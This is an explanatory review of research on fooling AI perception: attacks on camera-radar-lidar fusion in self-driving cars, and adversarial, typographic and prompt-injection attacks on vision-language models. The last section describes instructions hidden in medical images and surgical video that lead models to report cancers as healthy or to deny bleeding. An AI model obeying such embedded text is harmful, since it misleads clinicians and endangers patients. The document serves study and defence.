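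However, the number of queries doesn't fully measure the time and effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so an attacker in a hurry might prefer the method that uses more queries.

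An attacker with one target doesn't need a method that works on many others. The patches in the NDSS study failed on most cars, but someone who wanted to hide a stop sign from the one vulnerable model could have chosen a patch that worked in all three test runs, at least in sunshine at 5 miles per hour.

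## Do more sensors remove blind spots?

Adding a different type of sensor can remove a sensor blind spot, as the radar did in the fog example. It helps less with learned blind spots and can create new ones, because a fusion system has to learn how much weight to give each sensor.

### The case for redundancy

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object only 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 objects. If the misses have a correlation of $\rho$ and each sensor has a miss rate of $p$, the chance of a joint miss is

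$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of objects ($p = 0.01$) and their misses have a correlation of 0.1 ($\rho = 0.1$), both miss the same object about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as if their misses were independent. Even this small correlation means that the radar misses 11% of the objects the camera has missed, instead of 1%.

Engineers can't work out the correlation from each sensor's accuracy alone. They have to count joint misses, which are rare. In a test with 10,000 objects, they would expect one joint miss if the sensors were independent and eleven if the correlation were 0.1.

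Many things besides wet snow can make both sensors fail together. A parked lorry can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. The sensors may share a power supply, a clock or a computer. The models that interpret their data may also have been trained on recordings of the same drives, so a certain kind of object may be missing from the training data of both.

Combining sensors can improve detection as well as provide a backup. *CRN* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested a camera-radar detector of the same name on nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The measure was average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections. For cars 30 to 60 metres away, a camera-only detector scored 13.7 out of 100, a radar-only detector 11.6, and CRN 42.6. The two sensors complement each other because a camera shows what an object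 is and its direction but only roughly how far away it is, while radar measures distance well but returns few points per object.

Fusion also helped at night, when the camera-only detector scored 16.8 across all object types and CRN scored 30.4. CRN's developers ran these tests themselves, but its camera branch is a modified version of the camera-only detector, so the two systems are fairly comparable.

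### Three ways to combine sensors

Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting lidar points onto a camera image before a network detects objects. This lets the network learn from both sensors together, but Khan and colleagues note that early fusion needs precise calibration and a lot of computation. In middle fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's data into features, and later layers merge the features. In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the system combines the resulting lists of objects.

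Late fusion makes the combining rule easy to see. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of objects and reports a nonexistent object in 1% of empty scenes, and all errors are independent:

| The system reports an object if | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor detects it | 1% | 1% |
| either of two sensors detects it | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| both of two sensors detect it | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| at least two of three sensors detect it | 0.03% | 0.03% |

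Under the "either" rule, the system reports an object if the camera or the radar detects one. It still reports what the radar detects when the camera is blinded, but every radar phantom causes a false alarm. The "both" rule, which requires the two sensors to agree, filters out those phantoms but misses real objects when the camera is blinded. Designers with only two sensors therefore have to choose which kind of error to risk, whereas adding a third lets two working sensors overrule a faulty one.

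Middle fusion combines sensor data using weights learned in training rather than a written rule, and the result may resemble neither of the simple rules. Suppose a system computes $s = 0.8c + 0.2r$ from the camera's evidence $c$ and the radar's evidence $r$, and reports an object if $s$ exceeds 0.5. If the camera is blinded ($c = 0$) and the radar evidence is at its maximum ($r = 1$), the score is 0.2 and the system misses the object. A real network mixes thousands of features, so a corrupted image can also change how the network uses good radar data.

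*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most recent camera-radar models use middle fusion. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, use hand-written rules for late fusion. Such rules are easier to debug, and engineers can add fixed safety requirements to them.

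### When one sensor gives bad data

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes. Two of them, CRN and RADIANT, detect objects, and the other three estimate depth. The researchers altered one sensor's data at a time, using eight changes to the camera images (seven kinds of blur and a lens distortion) and three to the radar data. The table shows the effect of vertical motion blur on four of the models:

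| Model and measure | No blur | Mildest blur | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, average precision | 0.473 | 0.407 | 0.354 |
| RADIANT, average precision | 0.363 | 0.290 | 0.272 |
| Cam&mmWave, average depth error | 2.04 | 7.16 | 10.42 |
| DORN, average depth error | 2.38 | 4.87 | 10.33 |

The strongest blur lowered CRN's score by a quarter, and even the mildest more than tripled Cam&mmWave's depth error. Changes to the radar data had much smaller effects. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's score from 0.575 to 0.559, and adding false points equal to half the original number lowered it to 0.537. CRN's score on unaltered data differs between the camera and radar tests, so only the relative losses can be compared, and only roughly, because there is no common scale for the severity of blur and missing radar points.

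Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. Detection models commonly identify possible objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match one of them. This filters out false radar points, but it also discards real ones when the camera misses the object. In fog, a radar point with no match in the image may be the only sign of a stopped car.

The study has no camera-only model for comparison. It therefore shows that fusion systems can be fragile, but not that they are worse than a single camera. The tests by Kim and colleagues fill part of this gap, because they include single-sensor detectors. These are the scores for detecting cars, out of 100:

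| Sensors working | Camera-only detector | Radar-only detector | CRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.4 | 30.6 | 68.8 |
| Three of six cameras, all radar | 24.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 |
| All cameras, no radar | 49.4 | 0 | 43.8 |
| No cameras, all radar | 0 | 30.6 | 12.8 |

CRN did almost as well with half its cameras missing as the camera-only detector did with all six. But when one type of sensor failed completely, CRN did worse than a detector built for the remaining type. A designer could avoid this drop in performance by switching to a backup detector built for that type, provided the system recognises the failure.

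A missing image and a misleading one may also have different effects. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-lidar models through the camera, leaving the lidar data intact. They also attacked a camera-only model, a comparison missing from Zhou's study. All six fusion models used early or middle fusion.

In one test, the researchers digitally added to the road a printed pattern designed to hide nearby objects. Four of the fusion models were almost unaffected, but average precision fell from 0.886 to 0.553 in a fifth and from 0.824 to 0.353 in a sixth. The camera-only model barely changed, from 0.519 to 0.514. The sixth fusion model therefore went from much better than the camera-only model to clearly worse, although its lidar was working perfectly.

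The two vulnerable models responded to changes anywhere in the image, while the others responded mainly to changes on the objects. When Cheng and colleagues put the pattern on a target object instead, every model failed. The target's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156 in the fusion models and from 0.955 to 0.095 in the camera-only model, so lidar gave only slight protection.

They also photographed people beside a real printed pattern and combined the photographs with matching lidar data from nuScenes. The average detection score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the pattern works in print, but not that it would work against a moving car, whose camera views it from changing distances. Late fusion with an "either" rule would have kept any object that a separate lidar detector found, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

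### One object that both sensors miss

No combining rule helps if both sensors fail. Cao and colleagues caused both to fail by changing an object's shape, which affects both the lidar's points and the camera's pixels. The attacker had full knowledge of both detectors and used an optimisation program to slightly alter a digital model of a traffic cone, bench or toy car. The researchers counted a success only if both detectors missed the object, so even the "either" rule would have failed.

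The researchers inserted the objects into 100 recorded driving scenes in which the detectors had found the unaltered versions. The detectors missed the altered cones and benches in every scene, and the altered toy cars in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of detectors. Random changes of about the same average size to the cone's shape hid it in only 8% of scenes. Ordinary wear is therefore much less likely than a deliberate attack to defeat both sensors. The redundancy calculation is a better guide to accidents than to attacks, because an attacker can choose an object for which the two sensors' misses are almost perfectly correlated.

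The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a real car detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and an altered, 3D-printed cube in 1 of 108. The researchers then lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, with a cone less than a sixth of full size. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

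Cao and colleagues avoided large objects such as cars, which are much harder to print and place. They also tested software from 2021 or earlier and did not attack radar. A third sensor would make the attacker's task harder, though Khan and colleagues cite an attack that used physical objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once.

### Correct data from the wrong moment

Fusion also depends on timing. Cameras and lidars record at different rates, so the system uses timestamps to pair each image with the lidar scan closest in time. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that disrupts this pairing. The sensor data remain genuine, but the system combines an image from one moment with a scan from another.

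One detector's average precision for cars fell from 84.1 to 9.7 when the lidar data arrived one frame (about a tenth of a second) late. Delaying the camera data by up to five frames had almost no effect on it. A tracking model, which follows objects from frame to frame, depended more on the camera, and its accuracy fell by 73% when the camera data arrived three frames late.

The detection result may sound worse than it is. A car moving at 36 kilometres per hour travels a metre in a tenth of a second, so a detector using the older scan may find the car but put it a metre behind its current position. This can count as an error in the score. A lidar-only detector would probably have the same problem, but the researchers didn't test one.

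In the tracking results, the effect of old data is easier to separate from the effect of mismatched data. Accuracy fell by only 1.4% when both sensors were late by the same five frames, but by 60.5% when the delays varied randomly between them. Most of the larger drop came from the mismatch, so this weakness comes from fusion itself.

In a simulator running Autoware, an attack using old lidar data made a car miss an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues did not test the attack on a physical car. The attack also requires access to the car's internal network, which is much harder to get than a view of its cameras.

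Researchers have studied attacks on sensor fusion much less than attacks on single sensors. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 altered the sensor input and only six targeted the fusion stage. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, but according to the review, none gave evidence that it would stop the attack it described. Li and colleagues also list the fragility of fusion among the overlooked problems in their field.

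### Why a model relies on its strongest sensor

Training adjusts a fusion model to reduce its overall error, which doesn't require it to use every sensor well. Suppose the camera branch of a network produces a number $u$, the radar branch produces $v$, and the network estimates the probability of an object as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+v)}}.$$

If an object is present, the usual loss is $L = -\ln p$. Its slope with respect to each branch is

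$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = -(1-p).$$

Both branches receive the same training signal, and its size depends on their combined error. At the start, $p$ and the signal are both about 0.5. If the camera branch learns quickly and raises $p$ to 0.95, the signal drops to 0.05 for both branches, even though the radar branch may have learned very little. Researchers call this modality competition.

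Relying more on one sensor isn't always a mistake, because that sensor may provide more information. But CRN seems to have a learned blind spot, since its radar input contains information that it can't use without the camera. The radar data were good enough for a radar-only detector to score 30.6, but CRN scored only 12.8 with radar alone. Part of the gap may come from CRN's design, which relies on combining the two sensors.

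Sensor dropout is a way to reduce the imbalance. During training, engineers blank out one sensor's data in some examples, so the model has to answer from the others. If the radar branch still knows nothing, blanking the camera brings $p$ back to about 0.5 and restores the full signal. Doing this in a fifth of the examples raises the radar branch's average signal from 0.05 to

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14.$$

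Dropout prepares a model for missing data, but not necessarily for misleading data. A blurred image or one with a printed pattern still produces features that look usable. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest training on altered data as well as missing data, and testing on kinds of alteration not used in training. They haven't tried this.

### Checking sensors against each other

A fusion system can also use disagreement between its sensors as a warning. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the distances that the camera and the radar give for the same point:

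$$e = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sigma_c + \sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

$d_c$ and $d_r$ are the two distances, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are their uncertainties, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the camera measures 60 metres with an uncertainty of 5 metres, and the radar's uncertainty is 1 metre. A radar distance of 57 metres gives $e = 0.5$, which is unremarkable. If the radar measures 20 metres instead, $e \approx 6.7$, so probably either at least one sensor is wrong or the two are measuring different objects.

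The disagreement doesn't show which sensor is at fault, but earlier measurements may help. If the object was 61 metres away a tenth of a second ago and approaching at 10 metres per second, it should now be at 60, which makes the radar's 20 metres suspicious. But a vehicle that has just pulled out of a side road would also contradict the prediction, and ignoring it would be dangerous. The proposal is a design sketch that Zhou and colleagues haven't tested.

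Shahriar and colleagues tested a consistency check against their timing attack. It measures how well the last three camera images match the last three lidar scans, and raises an alarm if the pattern differs from normal driving. Its area under the curve on two datasets was 0.968 and 0.985 when the attack used a constant delay, and 0.918 and 0.881 when the delay was random.

These scores are good but may not be enough for a car. A system that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that number but delay the response.

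Consistency checks can't detect the cone from Cao's experiment, because both detectors agree that the road is empty. And if the car brakes whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can make it brake by interfering with just one of them.

### Do conflicting sensors add risk?

Tesla opposes extra sensors, arguing that they create ambiguity. If a camera and a radar give conflicting readings, the software has to select which one to follow, and it may select the wrong one. This is a serious objection. Older car radars, for example, measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road can look like a stopped vehicle. If the software follows the radar, the car brakes for bridges. If it ignores radar returns from stationary objects, the radar no longer helps it detect stopped cars.

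Ordinary measurement noise is not the problem. If both sensors measure the same object and their errors are independent, weighting each by its precision gives a combined uncertainty of

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}},$$

which is always smaller than that of either sensor alone. A camera with an uncertainty of 10 metres still improves a radar with an uncertainty of 1 metre, though only to 0.995. The formula fails for the bridge because the radar is measuring a different object from the one the camera shows. More precise distances don't resolve that ambiguity, but a radar that measures height can. Khan and colleagues describe such radars as an emerging technology.

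Some of the experiments support Tesla's position. A pattern on the road made one fusion model perform worse than a camera-only model, and CRN without its radar did worse than a detector that never used radar. A second sensor can therefore reduce safety if the system combines its data badly with the first sensor's or performs poorly when the second sensor is lost.

The main reply is that removing a sensor hides conflicts but leaves the uncertainty behind them. In the fog example, the camera-only system never had conflicting data, yet it missed 60 obstacles. A system with two sensors can slow down when their readings conflict. But needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so whether adding a sensor helps depends partly on how often the readings conflict.

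CRN's results also count against the claim that extra sensors generally do harm. With both sensors working, it scored 68.8 for cars, compared with 49.4 for the camera-only detector, and a large number of false radar points lowered its overall score by only about 7%. Cao and colleagues point out that robotaxi developers such as Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu also combine sensors. This shows that companies can manage conflicts between sensors well enough to operate a service, but not how much the extra sensors contribute to safety. Tesla's objection is a weak general argument for using cameras alone and is best read as a warning about poor fusion.

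### Can crash data settle the question?

Crash records can't yet show whether multi-sensor cars are safer because of their sensors. Khan and colleagues cite 617 automated-vehicle crashes reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, but this figure, like the count of FSD crashes, isn't a crash rate.

Any difference in crash rates between Tesla's FSD (Supervised) and Waymo's cars, which have cameras, lidar and radar, could come from something other than the sensors. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver in areas the company has mapped in detail. FSD (Supervised) works on a much wider range of roads, with a driver who prevents some crashes by taking over and may fail to prevent others through inattention. The fleets also differ in software, speed, maintenance and how completely minor crashes are recorded.

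Comparing driverless Teslas with Waymo cars in the same city would remove some of these differences, but it would take a lot of driving. Suppose one fleet has one crash per million miles and the other has 0.8. After $M$ million miles each, the expected difference is $0.2M$ crashes, and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{1.8M}$. For the expected difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance,

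$$0.2M = 1.96\sqrt{1.8M} \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \approx 173.$$

Each fleet would need to drive about 173 million miles under matching conditions for the test to detect the difference even about half the time. If 2% of those miles were in fog, glare or dust, each fleet would need to drive about 8.6 billion miles in total to allow a comparison in those conditions alone, assuming the same crash rates.

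After Tesla removed radar in 2021, its cars with and without radar could be compared, but the company was also changing its software at the time. A cleaner test would run two versions of the same system, one with radar and one without, on the same recorded drives, with each version trained for the sensors it has. This would show which objects each version misses, but not how many crashes would follow. As in any test for sensor blind spots, the labels would have to come from a source other than the cameras.

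## Are general models harder to fool on the same task?

General models are not reliably harder to fool than single-task systems. The answer depends on what causes the error:

| Cause of error | Which design does better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | Broadly trained models lose less accuracy, but the best single-task classifiers still score higher | Fairly good for photographs, thin elsewhere |
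| A difficult specialist task | Single-task systems in chess, unclear in medicine | Moderate for chess, weak for medicine |
| Small deliberate changes to pixels | Neither | Good that both fail, weak on which fails more |
| Words in the image | Single-task systems | Good that general models fail, but few direct comparisons |
| Simple geometry | Single-task systems | Moderate, mostly from older general models |

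### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison tests both systems on the same task and the same cases, with equally strong attacks. Most published comparisons lack at least one of these. Equally strong attacks are especially difficult to arrange. If a researcher has the weights of a public classifier but can only send queries to a commercial model, attacks will probably find more errors in the classifier, even if the two are equally fragile.

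It is also hard to give both systems the same task, because a classifier picks a label from a fixed list while a general model answers in words. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scoring rules matter on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. LLaVA-OneVision, an open general model, scored 43.4% when it was told to choose from the list of classes and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. It scored 62.0% on the same photographs when it could name the object freely and the researchers matched its answer to the nearest class name. Multiple-choice tests overstate accuracy instead, because the model only has to rule out a few wrong options.

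The labels matter too. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 of the photographs, and scored the models against both sets of labels:

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Single-task classifier | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Single-task classifier | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | General model | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | General model | 68.7% | 76.7% |

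The new labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7, probably because the classifiers had trained on ImageNet's original labels and learned some of the mistakes in them. In 1,894 photographs, the annotators found one object and disagreed with the original label. GPT-4o gave the new label for 38% of these and EVA-02 for 27%.

The classifier still did better overall. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers left out GPT-5 because of problems with its API, so a newer general model may have closed the gap. The new labels also aren't neutral, because the annotators saw a list of models' predictions while labeling.

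### Unfamiliar images

A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs usually does well on unfamiliar ones too. A high score under distribution shift may therefore mean only that the model is good in general. Effective robustness is a way to separate the two. Researchers plot the accuracy of many ordinary classifiers on standard data against their accuracy on shifted data, and fit a line. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes how this fit became the basis for research on the subject. If the line predicts a shifted accuracy of $\beta(a)$ for a standard accuracy of $a$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

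$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary classifiers with 75% standard accuracy typically get 50% on shifted data, and those with 90% typically get 68%. If two models both get 62% on the shifted data, the one with 75% standard accuracy has an effective robustness of 12 points, and the one with 90% has −6 points.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, had unusually high effective robustness. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web to give each image and its matching text similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image's embedding with that of a short description of each class. Language seemed a plausible source of the robustness, since a caption contains more information about an image than a label does.

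*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested this and found otherwise. In its experiments, robustness changed substantially with the source of the training images. The experiments ruled out the use of language, the size of the training set and CLIP's training objective as the main explanation. If this is right, a single-task classifier could get most of CLIP's advantage by learning from equally varied images, without training on text. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* still described the cause as an open question a year later.

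Some of the general models' advantage may come from familiarity with the test distortions rather than from robustness. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so a test with blurred photographs is a distribution shift for a model trained on ImageNet but hardly one for a model trained on the web. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures.

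One of the classifiers tested had learned from web images using CLIP's method and was then trained further on ImageNet. It sorted undistorted photographs into 16 classes with 99.8% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% with the mosaic distortion and 24.6% with unrelated image patches stuck over the photograph. After training on these distortions, it scored 80.6% and 67.4%. The distorted images therefore contained much of the information it needed, so its blind spots came mostly from its earlier training.

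The best of the 58 vision models matched or beat the best of the 19 human observers overall, which earlier models could not do. But Li and colleagues also report that the distortions were a serious challenge for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, compared general models with a top ImageNet classifier on several kinds of shift:

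| Model | Standard photographs | Newly collected photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups (single-task classifier) | 90.9% | 84.2% | not reported | 74.2% |
| OpenCLIP H (open version of CLIP) | 84.4% | 78.3% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 62.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 40.8% | 57.4% |

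The single-task classifier lost 16.7 points on sketches, compared with 9.9 for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it still scored highest. For someone who needs to classify sketches, the relevant measure is that score rather than the size of the drop.

The missing entry is unfortunate because corrupted photographs are the table's closest match to images from a dirty or badly focused camera. The single-task classifier also began as a broadly pretrained network, so its results don't show that narrow training is enough. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) argues that robustness to naturally occurring difficult images still lacks rigorous evaluation, especially for tasks other than classification.

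### Medical images

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, compared 18 models on 12 medical datasets. The generalists had learned from general images and text. The specialists came from the same model families but had trained heavily on medical material. For diagnosis, the researchers measured the area under the curve, and for questions about an image, the share of correct answers. The table gives the average differences, adjusted for dataset and model family:

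| Comparison | Diagnosis | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model adapted to the task | Specialists ahead by 0.04 (not significant) | Specialists ahead by 0.07 |
| Only the generalist adapted | Generalists ahead by 0.18 | Generalists ahead by 0.09 |
| Both adapted, on kinds of image unfamiliar to the specialist | Generalists ahead by 0.05 (not significant) | Generalists ahead by 0.06 |

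Adaptation improved the general models substantially. On one set of chest X-rays, their average score rose from 0.504, which is no better than guessing, to 0.845.

The middle row is useful to a hospital that could either adapt a general model to its own data or use a medical model as it comes. It is not a fair test of general against specialist training, because only the general models were trained on the task. The bottom row is fairer, but it covers only images outside the specialist models' medical training, where their specialization helps least. The researchers also could not rule out that some test images were in the models' original training data.

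This study compares multimodal models with each other, not with conventional single-task classifiers. However, the adapted models come close to being single-task systems. For diagnosis, the researchers froze each model and trained a small classifier on its image features, producing a system that takes an image and returns a diagnosis, like the detectors with frozen backbones described earlier. The study is therefore better evidence for building a narrow system on a general backbone than for asking a general model for a diagnosis.

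Evidence on true single-task medical systems is weaker. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four general models on surgical video. They write that the models detected bleeding and assessed surgical skill at a level comparable to that of specialist models in earlier studies, so the two kinds of system did not face the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the bleeding in all ten clips that showed it, but a model that misses a quarter of such clips would still have about a 6% chance of recognising all ten.

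### Chess positions turned around

Chess is a cleaner test because a position has an exact description and some changes to it cannot affect its value. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used these properties to test six language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received a position as text and estimated which side was ahead and by how much.

In one test, the researchers removed the pawns and then rotated the board by 180 degrees. The rotation should not change the evaluation. They counted two evaluations as consistent if they differed by no more than the value of three pawns, a generous margin. The best model was consistent on only 10.6% of the 500 pairs and the worst on 1.6%. In 818 answers, a model refused to evaluate a rotated position on the false grounds that one side had more than one king.

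The models did better when the researchers mirrored the board from left to right, with DeepSeek Chat consistent on 76.0% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 73.2%. A mirror image changes the text less than a rotation does, which suggests that the models depend on how the position is written. The rotated positions were also more unusual, so how they were written may not explain the whole difference.

The study by Hu and colleagues can't show how much more consistent Stockfish, a leading chess program, is than the language models. Stockfish provided the reference evaluations, and the study kept only pairs that it had evaluated almost equally, so it could not fail. Earlier work found that Stockfish also breaks such rules, but according to a later study that Hu and colleagues cite, it becomes much more consistent when it searches more deeply. A chess program has this remedy because it has one well-defined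 task. A reasoning phase might similarly help the language models, since five of the six answered without one, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

A second result shows the value of a strict input format more directly. The researchers created 500 illegal positions, such as boards with two white kings, and told the models to reject any illegal position. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of them. An ordinary chess software library, which checks positions against fixed rules, rejected all 500.

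### Small changes to pixels

Many general models use a CLIP-type backbone to process images, and the language model receives only the backbone's output. To test how far robustness depends on the backbone, Malik, Naseer and Khan built versions of LLaVA, an open general model, with different backbones (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026). Their attacker knew the whole model and could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

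The table shows average scores for describing images and for answering questions about them. The description score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The answer score is a percentage.

| Backbone | Descriptions, untouched | Descriptions, attacked | Answers, untouched | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| CLIP with later adversarial training | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
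| Adversarially trained on labelled images | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| Adversarially trained on images with text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

The model failed almost completely with an ordinary backbone. The backbone in the third row had learned to resist attacks as an image classifier, but surprisingly little of that robustness carried over to describing images and answering questions. Malik and colleagues conclude that a backbone needs adversarial training on images and text together.

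Their conclusion may be right, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text. The third backbone was also smaller than the fourth and was trained on far fewer images, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

Adversarial training of the rest of the model helped only if the backbone was already robust. It raised the answer score under attack from 25.9 to 30.2 when the backbone was the one in the last row of the table. With ordinary CLIP, it lowered the description score on untouched images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model scored zero under attack.

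These tests didn't include a single-task classifier. The closest comparison is the detector of AI-generated images that Musso and colleagues built on CLIP. It failed on every image under a white-box attack with the same pixel limit. The two systems did different tasks, so these results don't show which is more robust, but both inherited the weakness of their backbone.

A successful attack on a general model can do more, however. An attacker can only make a classifier choose another label on its list. Malik and colleagues could choose the false description they wanted from ordinary LLaVA, and their attacks produced it in close to 100% of attempts.

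Adding random noise to an image before the model receives it takes little computation, and it worked better as a defence than the researchers expected. It raised the ordinary model's scores under attack to levels comparable with those of robust models. It still worked when the attacker knew that noise would be added, but the researchers do not claim that it would stop an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

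Larger, visible changes can also mislead general models. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly located a phone relative to a bottle, then got the phone's position wrong when a canister appeared nearby. The error resembles that of the detector that stopped detecting a cup after researchers pasted an elephant into the image of a room.

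Bao and colleagues train a general model against an image editor that keeps learning new ways to mislead it, and report that this improves the model's perception. KataGo went through nine rounds of similar training and still lost to attackers it had not trained against, so a convincing test of Bao's method would also use a new attacker.

### Words that change a label

Text in an image can mislead a model that can read. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, traces the discovery of this weakness to Goh and colleagues. They stuck a handwritten label on an object, and CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label. Researchers call this a typographic attack. An attacker can do it with a pen, without computing gradients or querying the model.

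Misleading text in images affects most vision-language models to some degree. *Not What You Asked For* cites a test of 99 such models on real photographs, in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

A misleading word added to an image lowers accuracy mainly through its meaning. *QuISE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 88.9% on clean images and 57.1% when a misleading word was added. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the look of the word raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the word, or replacing it with a neutral or meaningless one, raised it to 86.6%.

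This vulnerability to misleading text comes partly from a small number of components. *Dyslexify* (2025) switched off attention heads in CLIP that pass on information about text. This improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22% and lowered it on ordinary images by less than 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also changed a few components of CLIP-type backbones, and general models built on those backbones then answered questions more accurately despite misleading text.

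In effect, these methods make a general model narrower. The modified model is safer for tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, one of the uses tested in *Dyslexify*, but it would be a poor choice for a car that has to read road signs.

A classifier trained only on labelled images can't use the meaning of a word that wasn't in its training data, so writing "healthy" on an X-ray shouldn't push it towards that label. It can still learn a shortcut from text, as the pneumonia networks did from the metal markers that identified a hospital. But to exploit such a shortcut, an attacker has to find a mark that the training data linked with a label. This is inferred from how classifiers work, because the studies above tested the attack only on models trained on both images and text.

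### Instructions hidden in an image

Text in an image can also carry an indirect prompt injection, which tells a general model what to do.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four general models on medical images from 18 patients, all with confirmed cancer. They added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. It appeared in the text of the request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before. The table combines all three:

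| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were tiny or almost the same colour as the background, so a doctor would probably overlook them. These worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast made the attack much weaker on the two Claude models.

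Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical instruction reduced successful attacks on it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

These models date from 2024, and the 18 images are a small sample. Newer models still fail, but at very different rates. Zhang and colleagues placed false text in surgical videos, such as a statement that there was no bleeding. When the text stayed on screen throughout, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro over all tasks fell from 80% to 50%, and that of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24%. Some of this text made a false claim without giving an order, so the test is between a typographic attack and a hidden instruction.

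Reasoning step by step was not a reliable defence. On the clips with bleeding, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The false text often corrupted the steps leading to the verdict, such as judging how the blood was flowing.

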